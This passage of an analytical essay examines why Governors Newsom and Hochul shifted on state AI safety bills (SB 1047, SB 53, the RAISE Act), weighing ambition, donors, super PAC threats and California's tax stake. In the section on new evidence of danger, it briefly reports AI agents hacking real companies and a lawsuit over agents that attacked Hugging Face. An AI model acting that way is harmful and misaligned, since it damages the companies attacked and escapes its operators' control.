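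On 1 December Newsom announced a smaller step. He would issue another executive order the following week so that state agencies could start preparing for AI laws that the legislature had not yet passed. *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that he wanted the agencies to "hit the ground running". He said four legislators had drafted bills based on the report. When someone asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, he bristled and said he was doing his job.

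The next governor, Xavier Becerra, agrees with most of this. According to Wolffe, Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He also said companies should not "get to grade their own safety" and had to earn trust through "verification, not pinky promises". By December, Wolffe thought Becerra was more likely than Newsom to call any special session.

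### The bills of 7 December

Members of the new legislature introduced more than a dozen AI bills when it met on 7 December, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). The bills are for the ordinary 2027 session, which begins in earnest on 4 January, so Becerra will decide whether to sign any that pass.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who questioned SB 53's definitions in committee in 2025, introduced AB 1 with the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, as a co-author. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the bill "brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been in the first place". Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 is stricter. It would limit the computing power that developers can spend on making AI improve itself, and require monthly reports on how they divide computing between safety research and new capabilities. It would also let the Governor's Office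 of Emergency Services restrict the deployment of frontier models, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI as part of the package.

SB 27 and SB 11 seem to go beyond Newsom's report, since it advised against an immediate cap. Newsom had therefore moved a long way since 2024, but not to the most extreme position available to a candidate who wanted to look tough on AI.

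### What the polls rewarded

Politicians had good reason to think that voters would reward them for criticising AI. Most Americans in both parties took the risk of harm from AI seriously in a YouGov poll of nearly 1,500 people in September 2026, and likely voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans to deal with it. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, report these results and a study of 21 Democrats who might run for president, including Newsom. Between January and mid-October, these Democrats' mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in their press releases. Technology became the second most common subject of those releases, after jobs and the economy.

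This supports the ambition theory, with two reservations. Reset Tech, a non-profit that campaigns for technology regulation, commissioned the study and had an interest in showing that the subject was popular. More importantly, the politicians mostly mentioned data centers and phone bans in schools. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, published on election day, in which 42 per cent of registered voters said that limiting data center construction was very important to them or their most important issue. A voter who is angry about a data center near her home may not care who audits a frontier model, so a candidate could have satisfied much of this public mood without addressing the rules in SB 53.

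But Newsom's rivals were also talking about advanced AI. In the week of his September order, Harris called for slowing its development, and Pritzker, another possible candidate, promoted the law he had signed in Illinois. In *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus*, Curi (2026) called Newsom a "presumptive presidential candidate" who "wasn't going to sit this one out". Newsom's announcement attacked "Donald Trump and Congress" for being "asleep at the wheel". Focal News reported that his administration released the November report in Washington, which is an unusual place to publish advice on California law but would make sense for a governor seeking national attention.

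Curi also points out that the order required little that AI companies did not already accept. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the two laws it sped up, and frontier developers were already working on ways to shut down their models. So in September Newsom could please worried voters without upsetting the largest developers. He could not have done that by signing SB 1047 in 2024, when most of those developers opposed it.

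### Hochul's re-election

Hochul's case should be simpler, because the voters she needed lived in her state and the election date was fixed. She sent back her proposed changes to the RAISE Act in December 2025, eleven months before the election, while her lieutenant governor, Antonio Delgado, was challenging her for the Democratic nomination. New Yorkers overwhelmingly supported the bill.

New York's procedure makes Hochul's decision a poor test of whether static ambition, the desire to keep her current office, made her do what voters wanted. If it had, she should have signed the bill as it passed, but she removed its ban on releasing dangerous models. A chapter amendment let her tell voters that she had signed a landmark AI safety law while giving the industry most of the changes it wanted, and few voters read the amendments. Newsom had no such option in 2024.

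Hochul's behaviour on data centers in 2026 fits the theory much better. Polls showed that voters in New York and elsewhere were deeply sceptical of them. She imposed a temporary moratorium on large ones without waiting for legislation and made it a key part of her campaign (Campbell 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She could have had other reasons for it, but it is hard to believe that the election played no part.

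On 20 November, after the election, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI systems to display a warning that their output might be inaccurate. Legislators had passed it almost unanimously. Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez had introduced it after Meta's AI system generated false sexual harassment allegations against several New York legislators, including both of them. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied her about it.

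Hochul restricted the industry before the election and sided with it afterwards. That timing looks suspicious, but New York governors often decide bills in November and December, as she had done with the RAISE Act in a year when she was not on the ballot. The bill was also minor. ChatGPT already shows such a warning, and few people would have chosen a governor because of this bill. Hochul objected, at least plausibly, that the rule would cover artistic and expressive material that nobody expects to be factual, which could violate free-speech protections. Vanel said he hoped to reach a compromise with her office in 2027.

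In late November, Hochul had yet to decide on a bill that would better test this explanation. Legislators had passed a data center moratorium stricter than her own, over strong opposition from technology firms, and she had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. A veto would make static ambition look like a good explanation of her earlier toughness, although she could reasonably prefer her own milder version. If she signs the bill with no election approaching, fear of the voters cannot fully explain her actions.

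### Ambition or new evidence of danger?

An obvious alternative explanation for Newsom's turn in 2026 is that AI had become visibly more dangerous. When he vetoed SB 1047, he had asked for evidence of danger. By September 2026, AI agents had hacked real companies. White reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor models whose agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If Newsom meant what he wrote in 2024, he ought to have changed his policy in response.

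In the earlier model, a governor signs any bill no stricter than 2g + c, where g is the strictness he personally prefers and c is the penalty he would face for a veto. If Newsom's limit rose from 6 in 2024 to 9 in late 2026, the incidents could have led him to prefer stricter bills, raising g from 3 to 4.5 while c stayed at 0. Or g could have stayed at 3 while alarmed voters raised c from 0 to 3. He would sign the same bills in either case.

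Newsom also commissioned a report recommending a strict bill, which fear of the anger that would follow a veto cannot explain. A governor who privately prefers mild rules and fears only that anger should hope that no strict bill reaches him. So either Newsom had come to want stricter rules, or he expected to gain something by proposing them, such as the support of Democratic primary voters.

The speed of the change counts against ambition as a complete explanation. The governor's presidential prospects had been improving gradually since Harris's defeat in November 2024, but he went from signing voluntary checks to exploring compulsory ones in about a week. That contrast is a little unfair to him, because a governor can sign only what legislators send, and they had sent him voluntary checks. Still, something more sudden must have prompted the order. The sudden events were the disclosures about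 rogue agents and the warnings from inside the industry. These both supplied evidence and frightened voters, so he could have been responding to either.

People who weren't seeking office were also changing their minds. Mowshowitz endorsed SB 27 in December and wrote that he would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have worried that the state would implement such a bill badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger is urgent enough to take that risk. Amodei and other industry leaders asked for a slowdown that would constrain their own companies. This makes it more plausible that the evidence was strong enough to persuade a governor without presidential ambitions, though it can't show why this governor acted.

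Becerra is perhaps the most useful comparison with Newsom. He will hold the same office, has seen the same incidents, and supports much the same measures, though he is not expected to run for president in 2028. A governor evidently doesn't need to be running for president to take Newsom's position. But Becerra had just won an election among voters who were worried about AI, and he has so far lost nothing by making his promises. He will have to decide on real bills in 2027, probably against opposition from some of the companies they would regulate.

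The incidents alone do not easily explain the split between the parties. Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, knew about the same incidents as the governors and moved in the other direction. Vance, another likely candidate in 2028, said that AI companies' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse", since rules could protect large firms from smaller competitors, according to Stokel-Walker. Politicians' existing beliefs and supporters clearly affected what they concluded from the incidents.

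Public opinion and the evidence clearly conflicted only in 2024. Voters favoured SB 1047, but there was little proof of the danger by Newsom's own standard, and he vetoed it. That counts against the idea that he simply followed the polls. It doesn't rule out that he was ambitious for office and sought the support of donors or party leaders, most of whom wanted the veto. By 2026, the largest developers had also become more willing to accept outside checks, so the evidence, voters and much of the industry had all moved in the same direction between his two decisions.

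The public record cannot separate the influence of the hacking incidents on Newsom from that of the primary. His staff's private advice from the second week of September 2026 might, if it discussed only one of them. His later behaviour could also settle the question. If public alarm fades before 2028, or if the developers turn against a state power to shut down their models, defending the policy would hurt him politically. He would probably drop it quietly if he had adopted it to win support, but would have to keep defending it if he believed the danger was real.

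## Did donors move the governors?

People with a stake in the AI bills gave money to both governors or raised it for them. Federal filings give exact dates for some of these gifts, but Hochul has not disclosed how much she raised in San Francisco while the RAISE Act awaited her decision. Even a complete list of gifts would not show that they changed either governor's decisions.

A donation can accompany a favourable decision for at least four reasons, and each would leave different evidence.

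| Mechanism | How it would work | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for a decision | The governor acts in return for the money | A message or witness connecting the gift to the bill; decisions that follow the larger sum |
| Access | The money gets the donor a hearing, and the donor's arguments persuade the governor | Meetings in the governor's calendar; the donor's arguments or wording in the governor's position |
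| Fear of future opposition | The governor avoids provoking people who could pay for attacks | Staff memos or polls about the threat; a change of position after it, perhaps with no gift at all |
| Shared outlook | The donor gives because the governor already agrees | The same views before the first gift; similar decisions where no donor is involved |

In the earlier model, payments and threats change c, the political damage a veto would do to the governor. A donor with access may instead convince her that strict rules would do harm, which lowers g, the strictness she prefers. If she already shared the donor's outlook, g was low before the donation, and the money changes neither g nor c.

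Nobody has produced evidence that either governor traded a decision for money, but that lack of evidence is only weak reassurance. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court required prosecutors who treat a campaign contribution as extortion to prove an explicit promise, and people who understand the law rarely put one in writing.

### Newsom's donors

Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel, had ties to both governors. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece on the 2024 veto, describes Conway as a Democratic mega-donor close to Newsom and Pelosi, with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Conway reportedly lobbied hard against SB 1047 and seemed to threaten Wiener's career over it. The piece argues that Newsom vetoed the bill because he could not risk alienating people like Conway, but this is an inference,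 since it cites nothing from Newsom or his staff.

Conway's recorded gifts to Newsom around the time of the veto were small. Follow the Crypto's *Ron Conway*, a list of his federal contributions, shows $5,000 to a political committee affiliated with Newsom on 3 September 2024. The Assembly had passed SB 1047 six days earlier, and the bill reached Newsom six days later. The sum is trivial for both men, though the timing looks bad. In 2025 Conway gave about $2 million to a single group that supports House Democrats. The $5,000 gift is better evidence that he was on good terms with Newsom's political operation than that it bought him anything.

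Conway gave far more the following year. On 18 June 2025, a day after Newsom's expert group published its final report, he gave $100,000 to a Newsom joint fundraising committee, which divides the money it collects among several committees. The list also shows $5,000 to Newsom's own committee that day, which may be part of the same $100,000. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53. Conway also gave to more than 30 other Democrats or their committees in 2025, including Maria Cantwell of Washington and Laura Gillen of New York, so a gift to the Democratic governor of his own state doesn't need a special explanation.

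Companies also hired people Newsom knew. Andreessen Horowitz, which led the campaign against SB 1047, hired Jason Kinney, whom Transformer calls a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist, presumably hoping to get a hearing from the governor. Newsom had attended Kinney's birthday dinner at the French Laundry restaurant during the pandemic, causing a scandal that helped the campaign to recall him. Ann O'Leary, Newsom's first chief of staff as governor, later became a vice president at OpenAI. But what Kinney told Newsom about SB 1047 is not public, and Newsom signed SB 53 even though Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both objected to it.

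The largest sums came through channels with no upper limit. California caps donations to a candidate for governor, but not to a governor who is fighting a recall or campaigning for a ballot measure. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, gave $3 million to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election. He gave again in 2025 to Newsom's campaign for Proposition 50, a measure to redraw California's congressional districts. Newsom was still raising money for that campaign when SB 53 reached him. By then Hastings had joined the board of Anthropic, which wanted the bill signed.

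California officials can also ask companies to pay for charities or state programmes, and must report such payments once they reach $5,000. Newsom reported more than $220 million in such payments in 2020, mostly for the pandemic response. Facebook, now Meta, provided $25 million that year for payments to nursing-home workers. Nobody had yet written the AI safety bills, so that money cannot have bought decisions on them, though it may have earned the company some goodwill.

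Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, although Meta opposed both. He had much the same wealthy donors in both years, so they alone cannot explain why he changed course. They could still have limited how strict a bill he would accept, with SB 1047 above the limit and SB 53 below it. But a governor who disliked heavy regulation would have set the limit in about the same place.

### What access is worth

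If donors influenced the 2024 veto, the most plausible way was through access, because Newsom himself said that the outcome could depend on the last person to call him. At a Hochul fundraiser in 2021, John Catsimatidis, a billionaire who has given to both Trump and Hochul, told the New York Times that people hold fundraisers because "when they call, they want their phone calls returned". The remark was quoted by LittleSis, a group that researches the ties between wealth and politics.

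In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get more access. They worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, who lived in the district and wanted to discuss a bill. All of these members had donated to political campaigns. The organisation told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the members were local campaign donors, and told the rest only that they were local constituents. Because the choice was random, any consistent difference in the offices' replies had to come from being told about the donations.

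| Who made time for the meeting | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior policymaker, including the above | 5.5% | 18.8% |

Donors were three to four times as likely to meet a senior person, and about five times as likely to meet the member or the chief of staff. The percentages are small, and the top row compares roughly eight offices with three, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But the experiment avoids the usual problem that politicians may meet donors because they already know and agree with them.

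The result transfers only partly to governors. The visitors in the experiment were strangers whose donations the offices knew little about, while Conway had known Newsom for years and could reach him anyway. For such a donor, another cheque may add nothing. A governor deciding on a famous bill also hears from many people, and Newsom had two experts argue in front of him backstage. Above all, Kalla and Broockman measured who got a meeting and did not test whether the meetings changed any votes. Their finding makes it likely that donors could reach both governors more easily than other citizens could, but it doesn't show how much the donors achieved when they did.

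### Who raised money for Hochul?

On 3 October 2025, while the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's decision, its sponsor, Alex Bores, co-hosted a fundraiser for her at a Manhattan restaurant. The guests included AI experts and software engineers, and the event raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election, according to a New York Times report cited by the San Francisco Public Press. The Times later reported that Hochul had travelled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Conway and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. Conway had opposed the bill for months, and Samuels wanted it to look more like California's law. Dayen also reports that Conway and Tech:NYC held fundraisers for Hochul in the weeks before her redline.

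Kristin Devoe, a spokeswoman for Hochul, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions" and that the governor judges bills on their merits. Any governor's office would say this whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

Hochul's campaign filing for 12 July 2025 to 11 January 2026 provides partial evidence. It covers the Bores fundraiser and the weeks before and after she signed. LittleSis counted at least $202,000 from 17 donors in AI, although the gifts it lists add up to $220,000. Most of that money came from people who would be expected to favour strict rules.

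| Donors in Hochul's filing | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| People with ties to AI safety research, Anthropic or effective altruism | 14 | $195,000 |
| Google employees | 2 | $18,000 |
| OpenAI executives | 2 | $10,000 |
| Microsoft's president | 1 | $7,500 |
| Meta | 1 | $5,000 |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophes caused by AI. Seven of the 14 donors in the first row gave Hochul $18,000 each, the largest amount LittleSis found from any donor. They included Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and two of his former OpenAI colleagues who had moved to Anthropic. Pritzker, who would sign Illinois's AI law the next summer, also gave her $18,000.

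These figures don't establish that the bill's likely supporters outspent its opponents, even though they gave nearly five times as much as people from the four large companies. LittleSis identified the donors of only 66 per cent of the money, which leaves about $1.8 million unexplained. It does not name Conway, and investors he brought to a fundraiser could be among the donors it missed or the ones it classed under finance. Rich donors can also give more than the official limit suggests. *Legal 'loophole' helps NY Gov. Kathy Hochul, Bruce Blakeman raise millions* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the practical limit on an individual's donations to a candidate for governor is much higher than the official $9,000.

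Nobody outside Hochul's circle can check whether Conway, Samuels or Bores's guests met her about the RAISE Act. Bragg (2026), in *As She Raises Millions, Hochul Isn’t Saying Who She’s Meeting With*, found that her office had published no schedules of her meetings after September 2024. That month's schedule listed 48 "private events" without saying which were fundraisers. Her office also refused to release her actual calendar, although it had released the lieutenant governor's to a radio host while she and the lieutenant governor were falling out.

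Hochul would have had to disclose more if she had joined New York's public financing programme, which matches small donations with state money. Participating candidates must report each fundraiser's date, hosts and contributions. Hochul declined to join, saying that the money could go to programmes that helped New Yorkers with their bills. Bragg and Garber (2026), in *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds — and a Fundraiser Disclosure Rule*, asked her campaign whether avoiding disclosure was a factor, and the campaign referred them to its original statement. Without those records, the San Francisco total remains unknown.

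### Did a super PAC give to her campaign?

The San Francisco Public Press also reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC, had donated to Hochul's re-election. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future wants one light set of federal rules in place of stricter state ones. Its main funders are Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman.

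The report seems to be wrong. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its federal filing for August to December 2025, shows payments of $11,039,408. It gave $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, its affiliates for Democratic and Republican races, and $500,000 to Build American AI, a related advocacy group. The rest went on lawyers, consultants and a poll. All but $100 of the spending is itemised, and Hochul's name does not appear. LittleSis, which reviewed every donor of $5,000 or more in her state filing, doesn't list the group either. Super PACs may not give directly to candidates in any case.

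In its next filing, Leading the Future (2026) reported paying out $13.35 million between January and March. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) traced $13 million of that to affiliated groups, so only about $350,000 could have gone to a later gift. An affiliate could still have paid for something that helped Hochul, and Build American AI does not have to name its donors.

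More likely, someone confused the super PAC with its backers. Conway raised money for Hochul and also supports Leading the Future. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that this combination was unusual for a Democratic donor who had backed Harris. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the network's money, records $500,000 from him on 21 October 2025. The super PAC's own filing doesn't list the gift, so he presumably gave it to Think Big, the Democratic affiliate, which began running ads against Bores in December.

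### Spending meant for the governor to see

The industry spent some of its money on public campaigns while Hochul was deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act. In August 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* reported that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator were backing a push to get her to veto it. Much of that push went through the American Innovators Network, a group that Andreessen Horowitz supports.

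Transformer found that by early October, the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year and spent over $100,000 on digital ads. It spent nearly $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act, which appeared more than 6 million times. It spent between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook ads against the RAISE Act and other bills, which appeared about 2 million times. Some of the Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. One lobbying contract included "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting local people to speak up for the cause.

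The network also sent New Yorkers text messages in the weeks before Hochul's deadline. Gounardes complained to the San Francisco Public Press that outsiders were paying for messages that "the RAISE Act will destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". The cost of the texts is not public. None of this was much money in a state of about 20 million people, and it failed in its stated aim of getting Hochul to veto the bill. If it influenced her, it was probably by showing that opponents were organised and willing to spend money, rather than by turning voters against a popular bill.

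Leading the Future was a more serious threat. In November 2025 the group announced that it would try to defeat Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Think Big released its first advertisement in the same week as Hochul's redline of 9 December. The ad accused Bores of writing a bill that "hands AI to state regulators" and would cost New York jobs, Dayen reports. The primary was not until the following June, which suggests that winning votes was not the ad's only aim.

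Bores told Rolling Stone, as quoted by Fox News, that the attack was "a message to the governor" and that its backers wanted her to fear becoming their next target. One of the people who had seen the redline agreed, telling Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." That was a guess, and Bores had an interest in presenting himself as the victim of a plot. But his own campaign strategist, Alyssa Cass, described the attack in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY* as a warning to members of Congress about the consequences for them of regulating AI.

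The timing of the spending supports Cass's account more than Bores's. By 19 February 2026, two months after Hochul signed, the network had spent $1.1 million against Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Citation Needed calculates that it spent $8.2 million in total, more than on any other candidate in the country. Bores lost the primary. At least 87 per cent of the spending therefore came after Hochul had given the industry most of what it wanted, which suggests that the network was not spending only to frighten her.

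It may have had both aims. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). One of the strategists behind Fairshake also works for Leading the Future. A governor who remembered 2024 had reason to take the group seriously even without seeing it spend $8 million on Bores. The public radio station WSHU (2025) reported in December 2025 that the group had also announced a budget of $100 million, although the group's filing shows that it took in about half of that during 2025.

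The advertisement is very unlikely to have prompted the redline, because Hochul's staff sent legislators a complete replacement for the bill that same week and had presumably started work on it earlier. The November announcement came early enough to have influenced it. The attacks continued afterward, yet Hochul made concessions to the sponsors on the reporting deadline and the new state office, the opposite of what one would expect if the attacks had frightened her.

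She also had less to fear than Bores. Her campaign had more than $20 million in the bank by January, and LittleSis cites a Siena College poll that put her 20 points ahead of her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman. An attack by AI billionaires over such a popular bill might even have helped her. Super PACs later spent a record $61.4 million on New York's state races in 2026, but *Super PAC influence grows in New York's 2026 elections* (Hughes, 2026) names only Uber and the sports betting industry as major contributors. The lack of a large AI campaign against her could mean either that the threat was empty or that it worked.

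### Money from both sides

The two fundraisers allow a rough test of whether Hochul sided with whoever raised money for her. If she had, Bores's side should have got its bill. Its supporters raised nearly a quarter of a million dollars for her in one evening, but two months later her redline crossed out every line of the bill. The sponsors won some concessions by refusing the redline, when she already had the money.

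With Broadway, by contrast, only one side was giving. Hochul raised more than $243,000 from theatre producers, almost exactly what Bores's guests gave, and then proposed adding $150 million to a tax credit for theatre productions, according to New York Focus reporting that LittleSis cites. This doesn't prove that donations bought the proposal either, since New York has other reasons to subsidise Broadway. But a purchase would look the same from outside, and the RAISE Act's supporters got no comparable result.

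The test has an obvious flaw, because Hochul may have raised much more in San Francisco, in which case the side that gave more got its way. Even if both groups gave the same amount, she had reason to value Conway's friends above Bores's guests, because wealthy investors can give again at every election and Bores's guests had come for one bill. Still, $250,000 was under 5 per cent of the $5.4 million she raised in those six months. The San Francisco trip would have had to raise several times $250,000 for its loss to hurt her campaign.

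Dayen's sources offered a more cynical account, in which Hochul let the bill sit on her desk so she could collect donations from both sides. The legal scholar Fred McChesney called this rent extraction in *Money for Nothing* (1997). A politician who profits from the threat of a decision has a reason to delay it. This would explain why both sides held fundraisers, but not which side she chose. Hochul also waits until December to decide many bills that have no rich donors on either side.

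The two sides seem to have had fairly equal access to her. As the bill's sponsors, Bores and Gounardes could already talk to her staff, and the October event gave their allies an evening with her. Conway and Samuels had their own evening with her. If both sides were heard, she must have found one of them more persuasive or agreed with it from the start.

In December 2025, Leading the Future was threatening Democrats who supported strict rules, and no group of similar size was publicly threatening those who weakened them. Public First Action, a rival network that favours safety rules and has $20 million from Anthropic, put $450,000 behind Bores only in February, Bloomberg Government reported. Fear can therefore explain why Hochul leaned towards the industry, which money and access cannot. Leading the Future's later behaviour is consistent with this explanation. It told CNBC that it supported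 the RAISE Act as finally signed, while it was still paying to defeat Bores, who wrote the original bill.

A shared outlook explains the same choice without any threat. Samuels argued publicly that copying California would create "a de facto national standard", WSHU reported, and Hochul gave nearly the same reason in her press release. She had promoted AI projects in Buffalo before the bill's opponents began raising money for her, and by August 2025 she had already blocked attempts to restrict the technology, according to Bloomberg Law. With those views, she had her own reasons to prefer California's text, and it would be natural for investors who agreed with her to hold a fundraiser for her. Her staff's first draft of the redline would be the best evidence. If they wrote it in early October, soon after Newsom signed SB 53, neither the November threat nor a later trip to San Francisco could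 have given her the idea.

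## How much did the state's economic stake weigh?

California taxes the pay of people who work at many of the world's leading AI companies, so its governor has reason to worry about any bill that might drive those companies away. That reason grew stronger between 2024 and 2026. Over the same period, Newsom vetoed a strict bill, signed a mild one, and then asked for rules stricter than those he had signed.

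### Why a governor might care more than a legislator

Each California legislator answers to one of 120 districts, few of which contain a large AI company. A member from a farming area who votes for a safety bill will probably not lose her seat if a developer later moves to Texas. But the governor answers to the whole state, and voters who lose their jobs can blame one person. The governor also proposes the budget, and so must be the first to say which services to cut when tax receipts fall.

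In 2024, Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Los Angeles Times that Newsom was "very mindful" of how many constituents worked in technology, and that the industry was "critical to paying for California's social safety net". The pressure he described is real, though he represents companies that benefit when a governor thinks this way.

Having the AI industry in their district doesn't determine how politicians treat it. Wiener represented San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and still wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Pelosi, who represented the same city in Congress, opposed SB 1047.

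### What California has at stake

Large technology companies pay their staff partly in shares. California taxes these shares as ordinary income, at their price on the day the employee comes to own them, and the company usually sells some of them to pay the tax. The state therefore collects more when share prices rise, even if nobody has been hired. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, estimates that this revenue has grown quickly.

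| Year | Companies counted | Yearly tax withheld on stock pay | Share of all income tax withheld from pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Apple, Google, Meta and Nvidia | At least $5 billion | Over 6% |
| 2025 | Large California technology companies | About $10 billion | About 10% |
| 2026 | Ten large California technology companies | About $14 billion | About 13% |

The 2023 figure comes from KQED's *Why California's Tech Industry Tax Contributions Are a Double-Edged Sword*. Part of the rise since then comes from counting more companies. The latest figure, from the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026), leaves out Anthropic, whose initial public offering brought the state about $1 billion in one-time tax in November 2026.

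California's Legislative Analyst's Office says tax withheld from pay makes up about 70 per cent of the state's income tax. In *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), the office put total income tax at $152.4 billion for 2025-26, so $14 billion is about 9 per cent of it. The state also taxes investors' profits when they sell shares. These and other capital gains reached 8 per cent of Californians' personal income in 2025, according to the State of California's *May Revision*. They had been that high in only three other periods in 30 years, and each time the market then fell by at least 20 per cent.

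In June 2026 Newsom signed a budget that relied heavily on revenue from the AI boom to delay cuts to healthcare (Yu, *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, 2026). Legislative analysts had already criticised him in January for ignoring a likely fall in the stock market (Piedmont Exedra, *Betting on the bubble*, 2026). The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) forecasts a deficit of only $2 billion at the end of that fiscal year, but deficits of more than $30 billion a year if AI shares crash.

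The state's stake in a safety bill is smaller than these figures suggest. Of California's five most valuable technology companies (Apple, Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Meta), only Google and Meta were among the five large developers that SB 53 covered when Newsom signed it. A safety bill would reduce the tax on stock pay only if it lowered share prices or led companies to move or cut staff. If it led them to move 2 per cent of the taxed stock pay to other states, California would lose $280 million a year, about a seventh of the forecast $2 billion deficit. A governor would notice that loss, but a bad month on the stock market could cost the state more.

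### What New York has at stake

New York's AI industry is much smaller than California's. The Office of the Governor of California, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that 15.7 per cent of American AI job postings in 2024 were in California, 8.8 per cent in Texas and 5.8 per cent in New York. More than half of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups that year went to companies in the San Francisco Bay Area.

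Hochul was trying to build an industry as well as protect one. In April 2024 she and legislators approved $400 million in public and private money for Empire AI, a computing centre at the University at Buffalo shared by several universities. She called it "our Erie Canal moment" and hoped it would make New York the next Silicon Valley, according to WSKG's *Artificial intelligence initiative could be New York state's next Erie Canal* (2024). Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence* puts the state's share at $275 million and quotes her saying, "Whoever dominates the AI industry will dominate the next chapter of history". By August 2026 the project had more than $500 million and ten member institutions, according to SUNY, the state university system.

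Empire AI serves university researchers, so the RAISE Act posed little direct threat to it. But a governor who wants AI companies to open offices in her state may not want the state to be known for the country's toughest rules.

### What the governors said about competitiveness

Before SB 1047 reached Newsom, OpenAI sent him a copy of its 21 August 2024 letter to Wiener. OpenAI (2024) argued that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to "leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. The letter offered no evidence that anyone was planning to leave, and OpenAI did not say that it would do so.

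Newsom was more careful when he spoke at the Dreamforce conference four weeks later. He said that signing "wrong bills over the course of a few years" could seriously damage the state's competitiveness, Bloomberg reported. His worry was about the combined effect of many laws, and SB 1047 would have been only one of them. He also said, "I want to maintain our dominance," but added that he felt a deep responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI.

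When he vetoed the bill, Newsom pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). StateScoop's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI bill* (2025) later attributed the veto to his fear of losing talent and investment. That may well be right, but his veto message focused on other objections, and he did not estimate how many jobs or how much tax revenue the state might lose because of the bill.

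A year later, his office cited the same count of 32 companies when it celebrated his signing of SB 53. Newsom now said that California could protect its communities while ensuring that the AI industry "continues to thrive". He had heard the economic warning again that summer in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter from OpenAI (Lehane, 2025). Lehane reminded him that the industry was "adding billions of dollars of revenue to the budget" and warned that a liability regime could push start-ups out of California. The letter reached Newsom's office while legislators were still amending SB 53. The final bill created no new liability for harm and exempted small companies from most of its duties, so he could sign it without dismissing OpenAI's warning.

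Newsom and his staff have also denied that the state must choose between safety and growth, both when opposing a bill and when supporting AI standards. When Newsom vetoed the bill on self-driving trucks in 2024, he wrote of worker protection and technological leadership, "We reject that one aim must yield to the other". In November 2026 Nick Maduros, who runs the state's Government Operations Agency, defended the proposals for mandatory AI standards in the governor's press release, saying, "We don't have to choose between safety and innovation." Neither statement shows what Newsom would give up if the two did conflict.

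Hochul said less about competitiveness when she signed the RAISE Act. She objected that the passed bill's duties were too vague. City & State reported that she attacked the federal government for failing to protect people and wrote on X that New York was "setting the national standard". The closest she came to an economic argument was her praise for a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states.

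But uniform rules can serve a state's economic interests. If New York's rules match California's, no developer can complain that New York is the harder place to do business. A governor trying to catch up with California therefore has more reason to match its law than to go beyond it. After the signing, Tech:NYC praised Hochul for positioning New York as a home to "a vibrant AI ecosystem".

### Could a company escape by moving?

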